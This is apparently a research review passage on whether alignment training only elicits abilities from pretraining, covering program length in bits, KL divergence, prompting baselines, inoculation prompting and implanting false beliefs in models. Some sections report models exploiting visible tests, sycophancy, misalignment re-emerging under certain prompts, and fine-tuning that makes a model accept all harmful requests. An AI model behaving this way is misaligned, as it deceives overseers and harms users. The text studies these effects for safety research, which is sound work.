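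Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can learn when training changes only its last layer, which converts internal activations into token scores. Mathematical reasoning required changes beyond that layer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no reason to restrict superficial changes to the last layer, and that training it changes many parameters but produces a poor score. Morris and colleagues' result supports this reply, since they trained only 13 parameters, which act throughout the network, and got far better results.

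Experiments on small artificial models show how fine-tuning can seem to teach more than it does. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) took models that could count one symbol in a string and fine-tuned them to count another. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so a model could keep counting the old symbol and add the difference. Fine-tuning typically put a thin "wrapper" of this kind around the old ability. Removing a few weights or neurons, or briefly training on the original data, brought the old behavior back. This happened where pretraining had supplied a relevant ability, and it is disputed whether pretraining supplies one for reasoning in large models.

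### The shortest program that does the task

Part of the disagreement is about words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", which the hypothesis leaves undefined. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with a quantity they call task complexity. A task consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. For a model with weights θ and a required score δ,

C(task at δ | θ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on the task when it has access to θ.

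The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks would need a very long program without the pretrained model but only a short one with it.

This definition is consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' results. A short program may bring a model to 70% accuracy while reaching 80% takes a much longer one, so accuracy can keep rising with more data even if most of the ability was already there. But the definition also makes the claim harder to refute, because the claim covers only "many" tasks and sets no limit on what counts as short. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they know of no principled limit. They also could not estimate how long a program would have to be without the model, so the first half of the claim is supported only by its plausibility.

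### What a text costs in bits

Task complexity is connected to likelihood because a program that contains text can use the model to compress that text. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, stores a text of probability P in about −log₂ P bits. A 200-token answer with a surprisal of 100 nats takes about 144 bits. If a model averaged 1 nat per token on the 750,000 tokens of *LIMA*, the training set would fit into about 135 kilobytes.

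Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program in Python. They counted the script and its data, but not the standard libraries.

- **Prompt programs** contain a compressed prompt and put it before every input.
- **Weight programs** contain the values of newly trained parameters, usually at 16 bits each.
- **Data programs** contain compressed training examples. The program decodes a batch, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decode the next one.

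A data program doesn't have to contain the trained weights, because it repeats the training. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applied this approach, prequential coding, to a set of handwritten digits. It compressed the labels to 4.1 kilobits, about 2% of their original size, with a network that reached 99.5% accuracy.

Like sequence likelihood, the length of a data program depends on the exact wording of the examples as well as on the behavior they show. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the part that training never makes predictable:

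excess description length = (bits to encode the n training answers, each just before the model trains on it) − n × (average bits per new answer after training).

Suppose the first 10 of 100 training answers take 150 bits each, the other 90 take 100 bits each, and new answers still take 100 bits each after training. The training answers take 10,500 bits in total, but the excess is only 500 bits, because 100 new answers would take 10,000. If the answers are random, training on them makes new ones no easier to predict, so the expected excess is zero.

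A few examples can be enough if they show which of several known tasks the developer wants. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem", and a single answer shows which. If 1,024 rules seem equally plausible and an example fits only one of them, it removes 10 bits of uncertainty, even if its label is yes or no. Such a label is surprising, because the learner gave it a probability of 1 in 1,024. On average, a yes-or-no label can remove at most one bit. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can often produce much of a model's maximum performance when training elicits an existing ability.

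When training teaches a new ability, by contrast, early examples should bring limited improvement. If a task depends on 50 separate concepts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to see them all. Donoway and colleagues also warn that models learn output format early, which can hide this pattern, and recommend scoring only the answer tokens.

Morris and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why reinforcement learning worked so well when training only 13 parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to store every detail of a demonstration, relevant or not. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per sample, but all of that information is about whether the model succeeded.

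### Bits needed for mathematics and translation

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, on GSM8K, English-to-French translation and instruction following. The table gives some of their results. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B, pretrained | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (0.5 kB) | 72.2% |
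| Olmo3 32B, pretrained | GSM8K | about 1.2 × 10⁶ bits (151 kB) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B, pretrained | GSM8K | 5 × 10⁶ bits (625 kB) | 67.6% |
| Olmo3 7B, pretrained | Translation | 3,992 bits (0.5 kB) | 34.43 BLEU |
| SmolLM3 3B, pretrained | GSM8K | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 GB) | 58.4% |
| SmolLM3 3B, post-trained | GSM8K | about 10⁴ bits (1.3 kB) | about 82.8% |

Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. The shortest programs were mostly prompt programs. If the 4,358-bit program was also a prompt program, 3,704 of its bits are Python code and only about 650 encode the prompt. The next six percentage points took about 275 times as many bits. Pretraining was essential, since Olmo3 7B with random weights scored at most 1.1%.

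All these lengths are upper bounds, because no general procedure can find the shortest program. The figure of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits for SmolLM3 is probably far too high. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up about that much, so the program evidently contains a complete new copy of the model. But the data for that training run takes only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that contained the data and repeated the run should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length.

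For SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B after their developers' post-training, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits brought hardly any further improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes abilities from pretraining much easier to access. They caution that both models' post-training data included training data for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test, which may explain part of the effect. A short program at this stage doesn't show that post-training added little. SmolLM3's post-training used about 150 gigabytes of text, and whatever it added is already in the weights, so it doesn't count toward the program's length. The same applies to Morris and colleagues' 26 bytes, which adapted a model that had already been instruction-tuned.

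### Program length and KL divergence

Program length is a single total for a whole task, whereas KL divergence is an average per response. A rule that applies to every prompt can therefore have a short program and still require a large KL divergence. Suppose that a base model answers English questions in Faroese once in a billion times. Making it always do so requires a KL divergence of at least 20.7 nats, or 29.9 bits, on every question. That is a large divergence for reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for using Faroese, the ideal policy would use it only about a third of the time. But an instruction to answer every question in Faroese might take just 40 bits in total. If the model did not already write Faroese well, the program would also have to contain material for learning the language.

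The two figures are similar for a reason. If c is an instruction that the model might itself write before its answer, the behavior B is at least as likely as the instruction followed by the behavior:

−log₂ π₀(B | x) ≤ −log₂ P(c | x) − log₂ π₀(B | x, c).

The last term is close to zero when the model reliably obeys, so the minimum KL per response cannot be much more than the length of the instruction in bits. Thirty bits is a large KL for a change in behavior, but a thirty-bit program is very short. Over 1,000 questions, the KL adds up to 29,900 bits, while the instruction is still 40 bits long.

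A target can also have a low KL divergence from the base model but take many bits to specify. One example is a list of a million yes-or-no questions with arbitrary required answers, where the base model gives either answer with equal probability. The minimum KL is 0.69 nats per question, slightly less than the KL needed to make refusal certain in a model that already refuses 48% of the time. But no rule generates the answers, so the program needs about a million bits. Training would have to teach each answer separately, even though each one is natural for the model.

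## Prompting as the baseline

Prompting is a natural baseline for training. If adding a short prompt makes a model show a behavior, most of what the behavior requires must already have been in the weights, because the prompt doesn't change the weights and is too short to supply much information itself. If one added sentence gets the starting model to do what the tuned model does, the tuned model may have learned less than it seems, even if the starting model never showed the behavior without that sentence. A long prompt can supply the missing information itself, so its success is only weak evidence about the weights.

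### Two prompt-based measures

One measure is the behavior's probability under the best prompt of a given length:

best-prompt rate at length k = the highest value, over all prompts c of at most k tokens, of the average over x from D of π₀(B | c, x).

The best-prompt rate equals the prior likelihood at k = 0 and never falls as k grows. Targets with the same prior likelihood can have very different best-prompt rates. For example, answering in verse and solving a puzzle by luck may be equally rare when summed over all contexts, but a five-word request makes only the verse common.

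The other measure is the KL divergence that remains between the prompted starting model and the tuned model π:

remaining KL = the average, over x from D, of KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | c, x)).

Subtracting this from the KL without the prompt gives the number of nats that the prompt saves. The tuned model's own probabilities cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

saving = the average, over responses y from π, of ln [π₀(y | c, x) / π₀(y | x)].

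A researcher can therefore use samples of the tuned model's responses to compute how much the prompt reduces the KL, without access to the tuned model's probabilities. Suppose those responses have an average log-probability of −180 nats under the base model without the prompt and −130 with it. The prompt then reduces the KL by 50 nats. If the original KL was 60 nats, the prompt accounts for all but 10.

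The best-prompt rate and the remaining KL can disagree because the remaining KL also includes differences in wording. For example, a prompt may bring the best-prompt rate for refusal to 0.99 and still leave dozens of nats of KL if the tuned model always refuses in one fixed sentence.

### Training a model to act as if prompted

Context distillation trains a model to respond without a prompt as it would have responded with one. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, applied it to their prompt of fourteen helpful conversations, whose 4,600 words took up space in the model's limited input. In the form given by *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023), training minimizes

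the average, over inputs x, of KL(π₀(· | c, x) ‖ π(· | x)).

The distillation loss is the KL divergence in the opposite direction from remaining KL, so it is averaged over the prompted model's responses. If training brought this loss to zero, the trained model would be identical to the prompted model, and remaining KL would also be zero. The prompted model's performance is thus a ceiling on what distillation can achieve. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) predicts that this ceiling will rise as models get better at learning from their prompts.

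Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from prompting it with that text. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a model prompted with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63 almost certainly continues with 64. Fine-tuning on the list instead teaches the model that such lists are common, which doesn't lead it to begin with 64 when the list isn't in its prompt.

The prompt's fourteen conversations contained no example of the assistant resisting a harmful request, yet the prompted models did better on tests of harmlessness, and larger models gained more. The prompt evidently brought out a whole character whose other habits came from pretraining. Distillation preserved most of the effect. It reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did, and people preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time.

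Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have significant limits, because a prompt may only get a model to imitate some blend of its training text. They wanted an assistant that is honest about its own abilities, but a model that imitates helpful people may imply that it can book a flight. It could therefore be hard to prompt a model to describe itself accurately, even if it answers politely after a few examples.

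### A prompt in place of chat training

In 2023, Lin and colleagues tested how close a prompt could bring base models to their tuned versions. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful and responsible assistant in general terms and gives three worked examples. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated responses to 1,000 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. Two of the three base models scored higher with URIAL than their tuned counterparts did. Llama-2-70B, the largest of the three, averaged only 3.33 with a bare question-and-answer template.

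*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared more models on MT-Bench, an established test that adds a follow-up request to each question and scores answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Lin and colleagues, URIAL | Lin and colleagues, tuned | MT-Bench, URIAL | MT-Bench, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
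| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 4.63 | 4.44 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-3-70B | – | – | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 6.50 | 8.99 |

The prompt came close to matching tuning for two of the models in the original study but fell far behind for newer ones. Most of the deficit was in follow-up requests. The GPT-4 base model scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the tuned version scored 8.96 and 9.03. Part of the problem was that URIAL's examples are all single exchanges. When the researchers added a second exchange to each example, the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for its tuned version.

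Some of URIAL's apparent success came from Lin and colleagues' decoding settings. They decoded greedily, always taking the top-ranked token, and penalized repetition. With these settings, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 made even the prompted model noticeably worse, while the tuned model did about equally well with every setting. Greedy scores therefore make prompted base models look closer to tuned ones than their probability distributions are, and remaining KL compares those distributions.

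Adding more high-quality examples helped until there were between 10 and 30. Searching for the best examples to add worked better with only three, raising Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score on first questions to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for its tuned version. But the search selected examples by their MT-Bench scores, so 7.81 probably overestimates how well they would do on new questions.

### Inoculation prompting

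Training data sometimes shows a trait developers want together with one they don't. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then removes the request after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tests this with answers to school mathematics problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both traits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions that lacked the instruction in English, but still often used capitals.

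Inoculation is the reverse of context distillation. It keeps the prompt in place during training, which leaves the weights less to learn, whereas distillation removes the prompt and trains the weights to reproduce its effect.

A simple model shows why a prompt that already elicits the unwanted trait should work better. Let q be the probability of the trait under the training prompt, and suppose that every example shows it. The trait adds −ln q to the training loss. The slope of this term with respect to the trait's log-odds is −(1 − q), so training pushes toward the trait with strength 1 − q. At q = 0.001, the loss term is 6.9 nats and the push is 0.999. If a prompt raises q to 0.95, the loss term is 0.05 nats and the push is 0.05, about one-twentieth as strong. The prompt does not elicit the wanted trait, so training still pushes toward that trait at full strength.

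Two experiments by Tan and colleagues support this account. In one, a prompt that closely resembled a working one but did not mention the unwanted behavior had no effect. In the other, they taught a Qwen model to associate the names Alice and Bob with capital letters and Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations after this training, but the same prompts did not work before it.

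In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly each candidate prompt elicited the unwanted trait before fine-tuning and how well it suppressed the trait when used in training. The Pearson correlation between the two was 0.90 for a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies on Reddit, and 0.57 both for sycophancy about mathematics and for code written only to pass the visible tests. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation between prompts. The wording also had effects that are hard to predict. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

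The figure for code comes from Mixtral Instruct, an already tuned model. When the researchers repeated the coding experiment with the base model Qwen-2-7B, none of the prompts elicited any test-cheating before training, so the measure could not rank them, yet several still suppressed the cheating. A prompt therefore does not strictly need to elicit a trait before training in order to suppress it, perhaps because a model can learn during training to connect the trait with the prompt that accompanies it.

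*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) gives evidence for this second route. Irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about honey, also suppressed traits in several of its settings, though not in the one with Spanish and capitals. Any fixed text in the training prompts can become a condition for what the model learns. This includes the wanted trait, which inoculation often suppressed too. Rephrasing the prompt in thousands of ways brought the wanted trait back but frequently also restored the unwanted one. Riché and Warncke conclude that elicitation strength is a good guide to how well a prompt will work but cannot explain all the results. They trained only one model per condition, so individual comparisons are uncertain.

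Inoculation prompting becomes unreliable when no prompt elicits the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a new cipher, hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write, and sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these settings. Inoculation adapters, which are small sets of additional weights trained to produce the trait, worked in all three. They are attached during the main training and removed afterward. A low best-prompt rate therefore does not establish that a target is unreachable, because a trait can be easy enough to train even when none of the prompts tried elicits it.

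### The trait under other prompts

Inoculation changes the contexts in which a trait appears but does not always remove it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Qwen model on harmful advice with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

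Prompts with a different or even opposite meaning can have the same effect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026, *Conditional misalignment*) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, the models almost never named themselves as Hitler. They nearly always did with the training instruction, and often did with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though the rates varied widely between training runs. Kwon and colleagues found that similarity between the model's internal activations is a better predictor of which prompts bring a trait back than similarity between the texts. For the capital-letters trait, the rank correlations were about 0.9 for activations and −0.2 for text.

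The likelihood of the training data under the starting model also affects how much misalignment remains. Dubiński and colleagues collected deliberately false trivia answers from five models and sorted them into five training sets by their likelihood under the model they were about to tune. After inoculated training on the most likely set, which had a mean negative log-likelihood of 0.53, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 0.2% of the time under the inoculation prompt. The rate was 8.7% for the fourth set, which had a mean of 1.60, and 7.4% for the fifth. A Qwen model showed a similar rise, from 2.7% to 15.8%. This fits the account that training changes little when the prompted model could have written the data itself. But the most likely sets consisted mostly of the model's own answers, so the effect of likelihood is hard to separate from the effects of other differences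 between the models that wrote the answers.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, found a partial remedy. In standard inoculation, every training example that shows the wanted trait also includes the request for the unwanted one. They took a clean 5% of the data, paired it with varied ordinary prompts, and repeated it until it made up a quarter of training. Across six settings, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts, and more of the wanted trait survived, than after standard inoculation. The unwanted trait was still more common than after training on clean data alone.

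### How far a trained behavior spreads

A prompt's effect ends when the prompt is removed, whereas behavior fine-tuned under one prompt may or may not carry over to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that this depends on how close the training prompt is to the model's default persona, the character it shows without special instructions. They fine-tuned two already tuned models on four behaviors, each under 15 system prompts, which gave 120 models. For each model, they subtracted the behavior's average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt, so a large difference means that the behavior carried over little.

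Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. Prompts that moved them further led to narrower learning, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. An intervention suggests that this relation is at least partly causal. They trained the model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then taught it sycophancy under that prompt. The difference between the training prompt and the others fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points. Matching the playful prompt to other characters instead reduced the difference only to between 11 and 14 points.

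The same paper compares prompting and fine-tuning on harmful requests. Qwen3-4B accepted none by default and 76.1% with a malicious system prompt. Fine-tuning raised acceptance to 100% without a system prompt. Judged by the acceptance rate under the best prompt, the behavior was close to the untuned model, because going from 76.1% to 100% requires only 0.27 nats of KL divergence if the rate is the same for every request. Prompting did not fully override the default behavior of either model. With a safety prompt, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2% of harmful requests.

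A KL penalty on the right context can reduce such spread. The researchers added one that preserved a reference persona while the model trained under another prompt. In reinforcement learning on code, the penalty cut the rate at which the model exploited the tests from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they checked, and the model kept its accuracy gains.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

A prompted model may also act as intended while treating the prompt as something it was told. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false statements in a marked part of the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, an already tuned model. They counted a response as showing belief only if it acted on the statement and did not cite the prompt as the source. The rate was 0.09 on simple questions, and when the model went along with a statement, it almost always cited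 the prompt.

They then fine-tuned the model on documents that assumed many other false statements, with each document preceded by the statement it assumed. On held-out statements, the rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 statements and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. A best-prompt rate therefore depends on the model, and training can raise it for a whole class of prompts.

The resulting beliefs were less robust than those of models trained on documents about only the statement being tested, both when a question presupposed the truth and when the user asked whether the model was sure and then cited authorities against it. Further training to stop the model from mentioning the prompt narrowed the gap under the second kind of pressure but did not close it. This training also rewarded what the belief rate measures, which makes a high rate afterward less convincing.

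Average agreement on first answers can hide such differences. Suppose a prompted model and a fine-tuned one both assert a false statement 90% of the time at first, but after a challenge the rates are 30% and 80%. On the first answers the remaining KL for this behavior is zero. On the answers after the challenge, it is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) = 0.53 nats.

Developers who need a behavior to hold up in long or hostile conversations should therefore include such conversations among the prompts they use to compare the two models.

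### Prompts nobody has tried

No one can try every prompt, so the best rate found is only a lower bound on the best-prompt rate. The 76.1% for harmful requests comes from one malicious prompt, and another might do better, just as URIAL handled follow-up requests better once its examples included some.

Searching harder for prompts creates a different problem. Bhargava and colleagues found that automatic search can force almost any next token by adding a few tokens to the prompt, so taking the highest likelihood over all possible prompts would make nearly every short output look natural. It is more informative to allow only prompts that a person might plausibly write, or to report how improbable the prompt is.

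Picking the best of many prompts also tends to overstate how well that prompt works when each is tested on few samples. If 100 prompts each elicit a behavior 5% of the time and a researcher draws 20 responses per prompt, there is about an 80% chance that at least one prompt will have an observed rate of 20% or more. Re-estimating the winning prompt's rate from a new set of responses corrects this.

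## Tests of whether the measures predict what training does

Researchers have seldom measured how natural a target is before training and then compared that measurement with the results of training. The most direct test of prior likelihood comes from attempts to give a model false beliefs, and the most direct test of KL divergence comes from research on forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while it learns a new task.

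### Implanting false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to treat 24 false statements as true, one per training run. For each statement, they described a world in which it was true, and a language model wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Llama was already instruction-tuned, so the study concerns distance from a tuned model rather than a base model.

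They sorted the statements into four classes by how hard they expected them to be to implant:

- events after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, which nothing in the training text contradicts
- events before the cutoff, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022, which contradict some training text but no basic knowledge
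- subtle falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance

A model can repeat a statement without relying on it, so the researchers also tested whether it applied the statement elsewhere. After training a model on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, they asked it for smart-oven code and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Other tests challenged the belief directly. In one, the prompt warned the model that it had just been trained on something false and told it to answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the belief for four turns. A judge model classified each response as matching the false claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded unclear responses.

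### Likelihood before training and belief afterward

To measure prior likelihood, Slocum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in which one option matched the false statement and another matched the truth. They computed the log-probability that the model gave the false option before fine-tuning, normalized it over the options and averaged it across questions. For most measures of belief, an S-shaped curve fitted to this average explained roughly 60% of the variation between statements (r² near 0.6). They also asked the model to rate each statement's plausibility from 1 to 10, but these ratings predicted belief only weakly. A model's probabilities therefore seem to be a better measure of how plausible a statement is to it than its ratings are.

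This score compares fixed options, so it measures a preference, not a rate. The belief tests also compare fixed options, since the judge chose between two versions. High agreement between the score and the tests is therefore weak evidence about behaviors that have no fixed alternative.

The curve also predicts the level of belief after training rather than the change that training caused. The first class consists of false claims that surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, did not happen. The model often favored these claims before any fine-tuning. Claims like this score high before and after training, so they raise the correlation even if training did very little.

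The researchers fitted the curve to only 24 statements and assessed it on the same ones. Much of the r² could come from the contrast between egregious falsehoods and the other statements, which a person could have predicted without computing any probabilities. A stronger test would be to predict differences within a class, or to apply the fitted curve to new statements.

Implausible statements also needed more training. Slocum and colleagues trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. By 10,000 documents, belief was already high on direct questions about subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff, but belief in egregious falsehoods kept rising with more documents. More varied documents also increased belief in egregious falsehoods. When the researchers held the amount of training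 fixed but repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, belief in one egregious statement fell from 80% to 50%.

Two runs with the same target, and so the same prior likelihood, can produce beliefs of different depth depending on the training documents. With the number of documents fixed, making them more varied hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but made it much better at applying the statement to related tasks. The credibility of the people and institutions named in the documents made no difference.

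### Beliefs under challenge

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues had a model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each statement and reported results for the best one. Like the fine-tuned model, the prompted model used most of the false statements in practical tasks and in reasoning about their consequences. When challenged, the prompted model often abandoned them, while the fine-tuned model mostly maintained them and sometimes tried to convince its opponent.

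Implanted beliefs in egregious falsehoods remained fragile even after fine-tuning. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In a test of six statements with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning of up to about 1,200 tokens had a negligible effect on implanted beliefs.

The researchers also examined the models' activations with linear probes, which are classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted statements as true, except for the most egregious. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true statements in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and looked for any direction in its activations that separated the false ones from the true. The resulting probes detected most of the false statements but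 missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Detection is only suggestive evidence of disbelief, because a probe may be picking up some trace of the synthetic documents.

It is also hard to tell whether a model believes a statement or is persistently pretending to. When the researchers told an untuned model to pretend that a statement was true, it did well on direct questions but poorly when prompted to scrutinize its reasoning. This is evidence that the fine-tuned models are not simply pretending. However, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that implanted beliefs may still be role-play or depend on context, and that checking for them is essentially the same problem as checking what an unmodified model believes.

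### KL divergence and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. Their parity network may give a digit any label of the right parity, and it also learned to classify pictures of clothing during pretraining. They fine-tuned it on digits alone, using either reinforcement learning or one of several sets of labels, and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. Each method produced about 500 networks, including copies saved partway through training.

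On the digit images, forgetting plotted against KL divergence fell on one curve for all methods, and a quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² of at most 0.58, as did the change in internal activations, with at most 0.55. Two different sets of arbitrary labels gave the same curve. This is better evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting than a correlation within one set, because longer training could raise both quantities.

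The relation was looser in language models. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71. They attribute the scatter to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

The KL of the starting policy relative to the tuned one predicts forgetting best, but naturalness is measured with the opposite direction. That direction predicted forgetting nearly as well in the parity experiment, with an R² of 0.93. For rare targets, though, the two directions differ, because the one that best predicts forgetting barely depends on how rare the new behavior was.

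The strongest evidence in the study comes from changing the KL deliberately. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues conditioned the pretrained network's probabilities on the correct parity. This gave an "oracle" distribution, the one closest in KL to the pretrained network's among those that are always correct. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on labels from a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network on both tasks. In this setting, forgetting depended on the distribution the network learned, not on the training algorithm.

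### Attempts to replicate the relation

Chen and colleagues, in *Retaining by Doing*, measured the relation between KL and forgetting in two small language models, each trained on three tasks with three methods. Across these 18 runs, the correlation was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning always had the lowest KL and the least forgetting. But between supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers and supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, the method with the higher KL led to less forgetting in four of the six combinations of model and task.

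KL divergence predicted forgetting even less well when compared across tasks. A Llama model moved 70.6 nats from its base model while learning an arithmetic puzzle through reinforcement learning, and it lost nothing on other tasks. A Qwen model moved only 3.0 nats while training on its own correct answers to general knowledge questions, but it lost 14 percentage points on other tasks. Differences in response length may explain part of this discrepancy. The Qwen result also limits what can be concluded from the oracle experiment, because training on a fixed set of answers from the nearest successful policy did not protect this model from forgetting.

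A second replication is less favorable but also less informative. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on documents containing new knowledge, then compared the KL per token on those documents with forgetting in instruction following and mathematics.

| Model | Documents | Correlation, instruction following | Correlation, mathematics |
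|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | Invented news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Invented news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is based on six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none does. The biomedical documents also generally caused less forgetting, so there was less to predict. The table is compatible with either no relation or a moderate one, though a relation as strong as the one in the parity experiment should have been visible.

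Padmanabhan and colleagues found a better predictor of which abilities suffer. Across seven benchmarks, the abilities that had improved most during the developers' post-training declined most in later fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. A single KL figure for a run cannot show which abilities will decline most.

Within one task, the relation looks more reliable. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes to be safe, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with gentler or more aggressive settings. Safety and helpfulness fell as KL per token grew, and helpfulness dropped sharply at around 0.3 nats in all the models. The larger models lost less at the same KL. Because the settings varied how hard training pushed toward the same target, the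 result supports using KL as a warning signal during a run but does not test whether KL is useful for comparing targets.

The results are probably mixed partly because of which texts researchers use to measure KL. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL on an old task's texts limits how much reward the model can lose on that task. KL on the new task gives no such guarantee, and the paper argues that restraining it prevents forgetting only when the new data resembles the old. For example, a model could change by 20 nats on arithmetic puzzles without changing on conversations, or change only slightly on news articles but become much worse at conversations.

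Some later work assumes the relation without testing it. For example, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) uses it to derive how much a training method will forget, so the derivation is not further evidence for the relation.

### Why training on a model's own samples stays close

Reinforcement learning usually ends nearer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning does, even without a KL penalty. Two differences could explain this. Reinforcement learning trains on-policy, meaning on samples from the current model, and it lowers the probability of bad responses. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately by comparing four methods on chemistry questions. A method that trained only on the model's current correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, behaved like full reinforcement learning. A method that learned from right and wrong answers written by other models behaved like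 supervised fine-tuning. On-policy samples therefore mattered more than the penalty for wrong answers.

Their theory describes training with a right-or-wrong reward as a repeated pair of steps. The first keeps only the successful responses, which gives the distribution closest to the current policy that always succeeds:

q_t = π_t(· | success).

The second step fits the network to that distribution:

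π_{t+1} = the representable policy π with the smallest KL(q_t ‖ π).

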